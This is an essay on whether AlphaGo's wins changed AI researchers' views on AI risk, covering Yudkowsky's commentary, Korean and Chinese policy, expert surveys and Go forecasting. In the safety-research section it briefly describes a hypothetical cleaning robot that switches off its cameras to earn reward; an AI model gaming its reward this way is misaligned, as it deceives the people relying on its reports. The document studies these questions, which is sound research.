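Krašovec too quickly dismisses another objection, from Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who noted that Go has fixed rules and a closed environment and that life is more complicated. This is a serious reason to doubt that AlphaGo's methods would transfer easily, though it doesn't show that AlphaGo lacked intelligence. A Go program can play millions of practice games, each with a definite winner, but nothing comparable is available for training a machine to run a company or a hospital.

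### The people who were already worried

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had been warning about advanced AI for well over a decade. When the Fan Hui result came out, he wrote on Facebook that nonprofessionals take alarm too easily, but he saw this result as a sign that little time remained, unlike Deep Blue's win or robotic cars. It alarmed him because it suggested that human intelligence isn't very complicated and that existing algorithms had begun to capture some of its foundations. He did not think that deep learning in particular would lead all the way to dangerous AI.

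During the Seoul match, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote a longer commentary, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*. He noted that professionals had thought the first two games were even, or that Lee was ahead, until late on, but he suspected that Lee had been losing steadily. AlphaGo's search maximised only the probability of winning, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by twenty, so it did not need to build the large, visible lead that people expect from a strong player. Yudkowsky called this an accidental illustration of a general danger, that people facing something smarter than themselves may not realise they have lost until the end. He added that AlphaGo was probably not hiding its strength and did not know that its opponent was human.

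Yudkowsky also drew lessons about the pace of progress. Ng had compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that going from the first person on Mars to overpopulation had taken only five months, roughly the time between the Fan Hui and Lee matches. He thought AlphaGo supported his side of an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected many AI companies to trade components and advance together, while Yudkowsky thought a single project with one important insight could leap far ahead. DeepMind had overtaken everyone at Go, but that is weak evidence for a theory about the whole economy, especially as Facebook's researchers were working on Go with similar networks at the time.

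After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying the result at least partly invalidated what he had written. He now thought the even-looking boards might have come from a quirk of the search method rather than from play beyond human understanding, and that AlphaGo looked "superhuman with bugs". The general danger he described does not depend on AlphaGo, and much of his commentary uses the match to illustrate ideas he had been writing about for years.

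People who knew MIRI have since disagreed about whether AlphaGo's win surprised the people there. One person who was in the office that week remembered the mood as closer to "here's a bit of What Was Foretold". Another remembered everyone around the institute being surprised that it had happened in the 2010s rather than the 2020s or 2030s, but could not say what that impression was based on. According to a third account, the group had expected this kind of progress but not its timing, and this was an important update for Yudkowsky and many of his colleagues.

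The third account best fits what Yudkowsky wrote in January 2016, which was that he had earlier named a sharp jump in Go as a warning sign in private conversation. A jump he already expected on schedule would not have been a warning sign. He has also said that he sided with forecasters who, as he remembers it, got AlphaGo wrong, and that he revised his views afterwards. So AlphaGo probably did shorten timelines at MIRI, but people there already believed that advanced AI was dangerous.

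### South Korea's "AlphaGo shock"

On March 17, President Park Geun-hye announced that South Korea would invest about 1 trillion won (roughly $850 million) in AI by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her as saying that Korean society was "ironically lucky" because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI "before it is too late".

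She evidently meant too late to compete. The announcement responded to two fears, both of which appear in a *Nature* report reproduced in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*. Many Koreans were worried about what AI could do, while newspapers worried that the country was falling behind in a crucial industry. These fears call for nearly opposite remedies, because people who fear the technology want it to be safer or slower, while those who fear falling behind want it sooner. The fund addressed the fear of falling behind.

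Officials had presumably been planning something before the match, since a five-year programme takes more than two days to draw up. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports that several companies were setting up a research institute near Seoul, which the ministry planned to support. In Kingdon's terms, a remedy was ready and the match opened a policy window for it. AlphaGo also helped spread the slogan "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which had been a theme of the World Economic Forum just before the match. *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* (Maeng, 2018) argues that this slogan and "AlphaGo Shock" were both so vague that people could use them to promote discussions already under way.

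People did fear the technology, though. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* recalls a headline about the "Horrifying Evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent's remark that many people had drunk alcohol on a gloomy night. *Us vs. Them* (2017), a study partly funded by the Korean government, interviewed 22 people about the match. The interviewees tended to treat AlphaGo as an "other", almost as a person, and dreaded it as a potential existential threat. This is the closest thing to a public fear of losing control, but 22 interviews can't show how common it was.

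South Koreans also had a more ordinary worry about jobs. World Bank's *What is Korea’s Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a second government plan, on AI's wider effects on society, and mostly discusses employment and inequality. SGGP's *S Koreans worried 4th industrial revolution will threaten jobs* reports a later poll of 1,041 people, in which 89.9% expected the coming industrial revolution to shrink the job market, up 24.3 percentage points from a year earlier. About three-quarters feared for their own jobs, but more than that thought the change would benefit mankind.

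By 2017 the main fear among Korean business leaders and academics was of falling behind in AI. The NZ Herald quotes the chairman of Naver, Korea's main search company, as telling employees that Tencent and Google had the equivalent of 300 armoured battleships, while Naver had ten wooden vessels. An economist in the same article said AI investment became a popular government catchphrase only after the match.

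### Was it China's "Sputnik moment"?

Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, made the best-known claim about AlphaGo's effect on governments. In a book extract on TVO's website, he writes that AlphaGo's victories over Lee Sedol and Ke Jie became China's "Sputnik moment" for AI. According to the Computer History Museum, he argues that the 2016 match led China to invest billions of dollars in AI research.

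The timing gives this some support. AlphaGo beat the Chinese player Ke Jie in May 2017, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to catch up with American AI research by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. Axios' *China declares AI war with US* (2017) connects the defeat to the plan, and adds that Beijing had blocked live coverage of the match. Chinese viewers had been able to watch the 2016 match, which is why Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, called it a "watershed moment" in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*.

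But Ding also noted in 2018 that Chinese provinces and companies had made AI plans long before the central government adopted its national strategy. They wanted investment and growth, and the national plan partly recognised and expanded what they were already doing. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, found that international capital and the Chinese state had come to talk about AI in similar ways. Lee's fund invests in Chinese technology companies, so he benefits from the belief that China now takes AI seriously. AlphaGo probably made a national plan more urgent and easier to justify, but China would very likely have adopted one anyway.

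The original Sputnik frightened Americans because they thought a rival was ahead, and the claim that AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment is also about falling behind a rival. A country can be determined to catch up in AI without fearing AI itself. *Anthropomorphizing AlphaGo* (Curran, Sun and Hong, 2020) compared Chinese and American newspaper coverage of the match and found that the Chinese press was more likely to present AlphaGo as non-threatening.

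### Safety research after the match

Researchers took three important steps on AI safety in the ten months after the match, though AlphaGo may not have prompted all of them.

In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with Dario Amodei as first author. It described five problems that machine-learning researchers could already work on, which was the kind of remedy Kingdon's theory calls for. Its main example was a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, or switch off its cameras if its reward depended on seeing no mess. The paper's opening sentence mentions Go, but only in a list of areas of rapid progress, alongside computer vision, video games and autonomous vehicles. The robot that earns its reward in the wrong way closely resembles Russell's vacuum cleaner, which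 he was already describing before AlphaGo.

That August, Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project. The centre's main idea, that machines should learn what people want by observing them, went back to Russell's work in 1998. The funder's interest also predated AlphaGo's win, as Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell, which had consulted Russell about AI risk in 2014. The win may have made it easier to raise money or recruit students, but the centre had a leader, a research programme and a sympathetic funder without it.

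The Asilomar principles followed in January 2017, at the Future of Life Institute's sequel to its Puerto Rico conference. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers, including Hassabis, eventually signed the 23 principles. The principles went further than the open letter by including a requirement to plan for "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI in proportion to their expected impact. Another principle warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. AlphaGo would be a natural example for it, but the text doesn't mention AlphaGo. Russell and Tegmark had already made the same argument in 2015 with the story of Rutherford and nuclear energy.

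OpenAI, which employed some of the people who wrote the June paper, also predated the news about AlphaGo. Its founders announced it in December 2015, before DeepMind told the public about the match with Fan Hui.

### Did AlphaGo pass the three tests?

AlphaGo does better on the first test than any earlier milestone, but only on the question of timelines. Within weeks of the win, Krakovna said that general AI might need fewer breakthroughs than people had believed, Russell said that existing techniques might be more powerful than people had believed, and Yudkowsky took the result as a sign that time was short. There is much less evidence that the win changed anyone's view of the danger itself, rather than of how soon it might arrive.

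The second test gives a more ambiguous result. By March 2018 researchers had acted together on safety more seriously than ever before, but mostly through people, organisations and ideas already in place in 2015. If AlphaGo had never played, the same people would probably have done much the same work, perhaps with less money and a smaller audience.

On the third test, the people who named AlphaGo as a reason for concern were already concerned. None of the researchers quoted here went from publicly unworried to worried within months and gave AlphaGo as the reason. Someone less prominent may well have done so, since interviewers mostly went to people with established views. AlphaGo was therefore mainly a symbol for AI researchers, though it also changed some timelines. It was closer to a focusing event for the South Korean government, which acted within days and cited the match as its reason,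 but the problem it put on the agenda was a shortage of Korean AI.

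## What do surveys and news coverage show about changes in concern?

No survey found so far asked researchers about AI risk both shortly before and shortly after any of the four milestones. But several teams have surveyed AI researchers since 2012, and one surveyed some of the same people twice. These surveys reached thousands of researchers, including many whom journalists had not interviewed. They contain little evidence that AlphaGo's win made researchers expect a catastrophe, though support for safety research later rose a good deal.

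### The surveys side by side

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). In March 2016, the month of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had AAAI send its fellows a single question, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers. A few weeks later, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). In early 2017, Walsh asked AI and robotics researchers about jobs and timelines (*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 2017). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated much of Grace and Salvatier's survey in 2019 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022), and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did so again in 2022 and 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of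 AI*).

| Survey | Dates | Who answered | Response rate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom | Nov 2012 to May 2013 | 170 people, including 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors | 31% | 2040 (most-cited authors: 2050) | Mean 18% (most-cited authors: 8%) |
| Etzioni, from AI Impacts | March 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | 41% | Not asked | Not asked |
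| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | May 3 to June 28, 2016 | 352 conference authors | 21% | 2061 | Median 5% |
| Walsh | Jan 20 to Feb 5, 2017 | 200 AI and 101 robotics researchers | Not reported | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) | Not asked |
| Zhang and colleagues, new respondents | Sept to Oct 2019, corrected in March 2020 | 524 conference authors, 296 of them in the forecasts | 20% | 2060 | Median 2% (includes repeat respondents) |
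| Zhang and colleagues, repeat respondents | 2019 | 49 people from the 2016 survey | 24% before exclusions | 2076 (2062 when asked in 2016) | Included above |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | June 12 to Aug 3, 2022 | 738 conference authors | 17% | 2060 | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Oct 5 to 24, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | 2047 | Median 5%, mean 9% |

The meaning of "high-level machine intelligence" varies between rows. Müller and Bostrom meant a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and Walsh adopted their definition. Grace's teams set a higher standard in all three of their surveys, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues kept this standard for the people they were questioning a second time, but asked new respondents about machines that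 do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

The dates also come from different calculations. Müller and Bostrom, like Walsh, give the median answer. The other teams fitted a curve to each person's answers, pooled the curves, and took the year in which the pooled chance reached 50%. Pooling the same 2016 answers in two ways gives 2061 or 2058.

To answer the question about harm, respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Müller and Bostrom gave existential catastrophe as the example of an extremely bad outcome, and the later teams gave human extinction.

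### Polls before AlphaGo

Müller and Bostrom's list of earlier polls includes none between 1972 and 2006, so it has no figures from around the time of Deep Blue. In the 1972 poll, the AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists, partly about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose overwhelming. The group was small, but nearly half of those who answered took the danger seriously 25 years before Deep Blue's win, so researchers evidently did not need a famous victory to think of it.

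In 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's victory, an audience that included many prominent AI researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

Müller and Bostrom began a poll in November 2012, soon after AlexNet's ImageNet result. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and respondents could pick several. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Artificial neural networks came fourth with 40%, behind two other approaches that draw on theories of the mind or brain. By the following spring, then, AlexNet had not persuaded most of these respondents that neural networks were the way to human-level AI. Nobody had asked them the same question before AlexNet's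 result, so 40% could have been an increase.

The 18% chance of existential catastrophe estimated in Müller and Bostrom's survey depends heavily on whom they asked. The largest group, 72 of the 170 respondents, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and gave a mean estimate of 24%, while the 29 most-cited AI authors gave 8%. Some critics of the whole idea also refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at one of the conferences from which the sample was drawn, replied that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more responses, far too few to show what the others thought.

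### AlphaGo and the surveys of 2016 and 2017

Etzioni's poll was the best timed of the surveys, but its question was the least useful. He asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which he defined, following Bostrom, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. Etzioni published the results in September 2016 in an article whose subtitle said that few of the people who should know believe AI is a threat to humanity.

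In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked the fellows whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he had been warning about the risk for years. They also correctly pointed out that Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Still, the poll suggests that AlphaGo had not convinced many senior researchers that superintelligence was near, although some may have answered before the match.

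The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues is more informative. It began on May 3, seven weeks after AlphaGo's last game in Seoul. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 20% chance of having an extremely good long-run effect and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give higher priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and 12% wanted lower priority. A 5% chance of something like human extinction is a substantial risk, so many of these researchers had accepted that the danger was real enough to study. But there are no comparable figures from 2015, and the researchers may have thought the same before they heard of AlphaGo.

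Müller and Bostrom's poll is a poor substitute for the missing baseline, because its respondents may differ too much from those of later surveys. Walsh used it as a baseline for timelines, keeping its definition so that he could compare the answers. He noted that recent advances in areas such as deep learning might have brought the expected date forward, but his AI researchers gave 2061, 21 years later than the 2040 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents. ImageNet and AlphaGo are very unlikely to have made researchers expect human-level machines two decades later. Walsh reasonably attributed the gap to the earlier sample, since people who go to conferences on general intelligence probably expect such machines sooner than most. Even the most-cited authors in the earlier poll had said 2050, however, so a change of sample can easily produce a difference of ten years or more.

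### The researchers questioned twice

Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by going back to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 to usable 2016 answers to the same question. In 2016, these 49 gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062, which was 46 years away. In 2019, they gave 2076, which was 57 years away. The change was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that their timelines were getting shorter.

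The new respondents in 2019 gave a date of 2060, compared with 2058 in 2016, calculated the same way. The new respondents were also judging an easier standard, which should have produced an earlier date if nothing else had changed.

Researchers did notice progress on particular tasks. For 13 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 2019 respondents expected success sooner than the 2016 respondents had. The expected date for an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. But people's forecasts for such tasks did not correlate significantly with their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence. This may help explain why a win at Go could impress people without changing their general timelines.

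The 2019 respondents were also no more pessimistic about AI's consequences than those in 2016. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2%, down from 5%. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is "on balance good", their average expectation rose from 0.52 to 0.59, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This comparison cannot show whether AlphaGo's win in March 2016 frightened researchers, because the first round took place after the match. Any fear it caused would already have been in the first set of answers, and a brief shock that wore off by 2019 would even fit the longer timelines of the 49 repeat respondents. The comparison does count against the idea that researchers absorbed AlphaGo's win and grew steadily more pessimistic over the next three years.

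### Timelines and concern moved at different times

The first large change in the timelines came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Grace and colleagues had widened their sample from two conferences to six venues, but respondents from the original two answered much like the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change.

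Over the same period, the median chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers' fears should have risen sharply if they simply followed timelines.

In 2016, about 49% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research higher priority (the first report of the survey gives 48%). The figure rose to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, so nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year. With 167 people answering the question about safety research in 2016 and 263 in 2022, the rise of 19 percentage points is much too large to be due to sampling error.

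AlphaGo could have had a delayed effect on that rise, but the six years also included a great deal of other progress, new safety organisations and a lot of public argument about AI. Researchers seem to have become less hopeful about an extremely good outcome after late 2019, when Birkland's two-year window for AlphaGo had long since closed. The median respondent gave such an outcome a 20% chance in both 2016 and 2019, but only 10% in 2022.

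Wanting more safety research is also a fairly mild form of concern. In 2023, 54% of respondents said Russell's argument about machines doing exactly what people ask for, instead of what they want, pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet they did not generally think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. And 55% said people's worries about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

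*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and only 35% chose a slower one. The two questions are too different to measure a change, but opinion has probably shifted further since 2023, at least somewhat.

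A monthly survey of a fixed panel of experts in 2015 and 2016 could have shown within weeks how AlphaGo changed researchers' views. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of this kind, now run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. In the spring of 2026 the institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium". Among experts who responded both times, the average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The question measured how important they expected AI to be, not how dangerous.

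### How firm are the answers?

Many researchers may not have had a settled view for a survey to measure. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. These should be nearly the same event, but the pooled answers were 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. Alexander suggests in *Through a Glass Darkly* that people without a clear view pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, so the expected date gets later as time passes. If researchers had repeated "45 years" in 2022, the date would have moved from 2061 to 2067. It actually moved to 2060, so they weren't only repeating the number. But for the 32 specific tasks in the survey, the median forecast date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022.

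Alexander also found that researchers did not always know about milestones that AI had already reached. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker. Three years later, the survey's respondents predicted that AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Some may have assumed that the question meant something harder, since nobody would ask about something AI had already done. But that would not explain why they gave similar forecasts for tasks that ChatGPT managed a few months after the survey. Most AI researchers must have heard about AlphaGo, which was much more famous than Pluribus, but a public victory over human champions does not automatically change what specialists expect.

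Wording also affects estimates of danger. In 2023, respondents' mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that when Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of the same respondents directly about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the mean was 16.2%. That gap of about seven points is larger than the five-point fall in the mean for extremely bad outcomes between 2022 and 2023, so a change of wording can shift estimates more than a year of rapid progress.

 

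Critics also doubt that the respondents represent the field. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that Grace's team had left out AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. But only about 10% of the respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so people with a special interest in the subject probably did not dominate the results.

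### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

News coverage goes back far enough to include Deep Blue, although it doesn't show what researchers thought. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) draws on more than three million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and mid-2016.

Fast and Horvitz picked out the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to label each one. The workers rated how relevant the paragraph was to AI and how optimistic it was. They also marked which hopes or concerns from a fixed list it expressed, such as better healthcare, lost jobs and humans losing control of powerful AI systems. A hope or concern counted if at least one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses,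 about a fifth of the marks were wrong. Requiring two workers to agree removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases.

AI's share of the newspaper's articles was lowest in 1995 and began to rise steeply in late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Loss of control was mentioned only 231 times in thirty years, but its share of AI articles more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study.

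Fast and Horvitz do not report a jump in 1997, 2011, 2012 or 2016. They call the cause of the rise after 2009 unclear, but note that it followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel. Their examples of articles about losing control or dangerous machines come from that story and a 2015 article about Musk's and Hawking's worries. Watson is one of their examples of hope, from a 2013 article about computers helping doctors diagnose patients. These are only examples, but they suggest that prominent people's warnings did more than machines' victories to get the newspaper to cover loss of control.

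Deep Blue affected which subjects the newspaper associated with AI. Fast and Horvitz looked for the subject keywords most closely tied to AI articles in each period, and "chess" stands out in 1995–1999. The list for 2010–2015 includes "computer vision" and "doomsday". A keyword shows only that the subjects appeared together, so "chess" is evidence of attention but not of fear.

The study's data stop two or three months after the Lee match, too early to show any lasting effect of AlphaGo. It would also miss articles that called Deep Blue only a "computer", which matters because IBM avoided the term "AI" in 1997. Fast and Horvitz found that talk of losing control of AI rose similarly on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend was peculiar to one newspaper, though most Reddit users are not AI researchers either.

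### How large a change could have gone unnoticed?

The surveys could have missed a fairly large change in concern, even if they had been better timed. If someone had asked another 167 researchers in February 2016 whether safety research deserved higher priority, the usual 95% margin for the difference between the two samples would have been 1.96 × √(2 × 0.49 × 0.51 / 167), or about 11 percentage points. If AlphaGo had persuaded one researcher in ten to support more safety research, the two surveys would have missed the change slightly more than half the time. For timelines, Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish a 14-year shift among 49 people from chance.

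The newspaper figures are no better at detecting small changes. The 231 mentions of losing control average fewer than eight a year. If the underlying rate had been constant, chance would usually have produced about 3 to 13 mentions in a given year, so a famous match would have had to nearly double the number before anyone could be confident of an effect.

Medians can also hide a change among the most worried researchers, who matter most. If 20 out of 100 researchers already put the chance of catastrophe at 20% or more, and a match led all 20 to raise their estimates to 50%, the median for the whole group would not change. These surveys also would not have reliably detected it if one researcher in fifty had changed their mind. Among the 1,634 people whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2016, that would have been about 33 researchers, nearly three times as many as Russell had wanted for his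 retreat on AI risk two years earlier.

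## How surprising were the wins, and how far should they have changed minds?

We can't tell from the surveys exactly how far the wins changed researchers' minds, but we can still ask how far they should have. That depends partly on what people had expected. The best-known early forecast put a computer's victory at chess decades too soon, while several prominent forecasts put victory at Go years too late.

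### Forecasts for chess

Optimism about computer chess predates the first chess programs. *Computer Chess Timeline* (Wall, 2020) reports that advertisements in 1948 described the UNIVAC computer as so strong that no human could beat it at chess or gin rummy. Yet *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*, an essay on the field's history, notes that even in 1950 no programs played chess.

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the text of a banquet speech Simon gave in November 1957, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. They made three similar predictions about mathematics, music and psychology. They had little evidence to support them, and admitted that successful examples were "still very few" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). One computer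 played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. Their deadline passed nearly thirty years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

By the 1980s chess machines were playing in human tournaments and earning ratings, which gave forecasters something better than intuition. In chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% against them. Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, reached about 2,250 in 1983, and Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, reached about 2,550 in 1988, a gain of 60 points a year. Kasparov's rating was about 2,800, so at that rate machines would have made up the remaining 250 points in just over four years, by about 1992. The machines had American ratings, which tended to run higher than Kasparov's international one, so a careful forecaster might have added a year or two. By this estimate, Deep Blue's win in 1997 was,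 if anything, a few years late.

*ComputerChess History*, written at the University of Alberta before Kasparov's defeat, was nearly right in predicting that beating him might "still take a few years" but that humans would inevitably have to concede.

In 1996 McDermott told his students to expect a wait of many years, which was out of line with this trend. The match he had just seen also pointed to an earlier date. Deep Blue scored two points out of six, as expected of a player rated about 120 points lower, and a computer that gained 60 points a year would close that gap in two years. Six games are too few for a firm estimate, however.

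### Forecasts for Go

In June 2012 computer scientists met to celebrate the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. They included 33 winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. During a panel discussion, someone asked when a computer would beat the best human Go players. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system and helped build Belle, answered with a story about a computer chess championship in about 1980. Someone there had asked the participants when a machine would beat the world champion, and everyone except Thompson guessed far too early. He guessed 2011, which was 14 years too late.

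The moderator then asked for a show of hands, starting at 90 years and coming down ten years at a time. A fair number raised their hands at ten years. When he asked who expected it in less than ten, only one man responded, and people laughed. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui a little over three years later.

This show of hands is weak evidence of what people expected. The moderator seems to have meant "within 90 years", but some people apparently took him to mean "about 90 years from now", so those who chose ten years may have included people who expected a win sooner. Many never raised their hands, and Thompson had just warned everyone against optimism. Even the man who was right gave an odd reason, progress in analysing facial expressions, which has little to do with the game.

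Specialists' forecasts are better evidence. *The Mystery of Go*, a 2014 *Wired* article, quotes Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, as saying that a machine would win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", though he added that he didn't like making predictions. The article warns that even this might be too optimistic. In 2007, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had also forecast a win in about ten years. He was almost exactly right about the timing, but he doubted that Monte Carlo methods, which AlphaGo used, would play a significant role. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs were improving by about one grade a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade.

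Others expected it sooner. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake humans in four years, which was one year off. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, that it would take five years at most. Well before the news about AlphaGo, Brundage had said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic. He later pointed out that nobody had rigorously surveyed experts about Go, so the common claim that they thought a win was a decade away rested on a few selected opinions.

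Much of the surprise was also over before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, because the Fan Hui result had been public since January. On the eve of the match, forecasts on two public sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Yudkowsky remembers a figure of around 20% from a smaller group of especially successful forecasters. Even if he is right, an event with a 20% chance is not very surprising when it happens.

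### Extending the line

Go forecasters could agree about the rate of progress and still predict very different dates, because they disagreed about how far behind the best humans programs were. The usual unit for this gap is the stone, a free move that the weaker player gets at the start. A program that is G stones weaker than the best humans and gains r stones a year will catch up in G / r years.

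In mid-2012 the Go program Zen was ranked 5 dan, a strong amateur level, on an online server. Go programs had been gaining about one stone a year for decades, and the world's best player was less than five stones stronger than Zen. At that rate, Zen would catch up by about 2017. A game that March suggested a similar gap, as Zen beat one of the world's best players after receiving a four-stone handicap. The estimated gap could be off by a stone or two, partly because rating systems differ in the strength they assign to the same rank.

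| Starting point | Gap to the top | Gain per year | Date of catching up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zen in 2012 | 5 stones | 1 stone | 2017 |
| Zen in 2012, with a two-stone error either way | 3 or 7 stones | 1 stone | 2015 or 2019 |
| Usual handicap against professionals in 2014 | 4 stones | 1 stone | 2018 |
| The same handicap, with slower progress | 4 stones | 0.4 stones | 2024 |
| Bostrom's forecast in 2014 | About 10 grades | 1 grade | 2024 |

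Bostrom's estimate of a decade implies a gap of about ten grades. One could get such a number by counting each of the nine professional ranks as a full grade. But professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ranks, so a program that gains one stone in strength can pass several of them.

Coulom knew how large the handicap was, so his forecast makes sense only if he expected progress to slow to about 0.4 stones a year. That was not unreasonable, because the highest rank any program had achieved online had been rising more slowly.

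These calculations look better now than they would have at the time. The one that starts from Zen's rank in 2012 comes from someone who already knew AlphaGo had won, and it is easy to pick the right trend afterwards. Yamashita made his forecast before the win, but if he had repeated it in early 2015, the recent slowdown would probably have led him to predict a later date.

### How much of the jump was hardware?

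AlphaGo still arrived before most of these dates, and Brundage argued in early 2016 that its computing resources explained much of the jump. The largest version DeepMind tested used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. DeepMind's tests showed that changing the hardware alone could move AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional one. An 800-point gap means the stronger version should win about 99% of games against the weaker one.

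The AlphaGo project also had 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two on Facebook's program. The long-run trend came mostly from small teams with modest computers, so it wasn't evidence of what would happen once Google spent heavily on the problem. Brundage concluded that people should be slightly less impressed by how sudden the win was.

Hardware can't be the whole explanation, though. DeepMind reported in its *Nature* paper that AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Those opponents did not include the newest programs, some of which had also begun to use neural networks. Facebook's program had gained two or three grades in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016. So Go programs were already improving faster before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, and for some of the same reasons.

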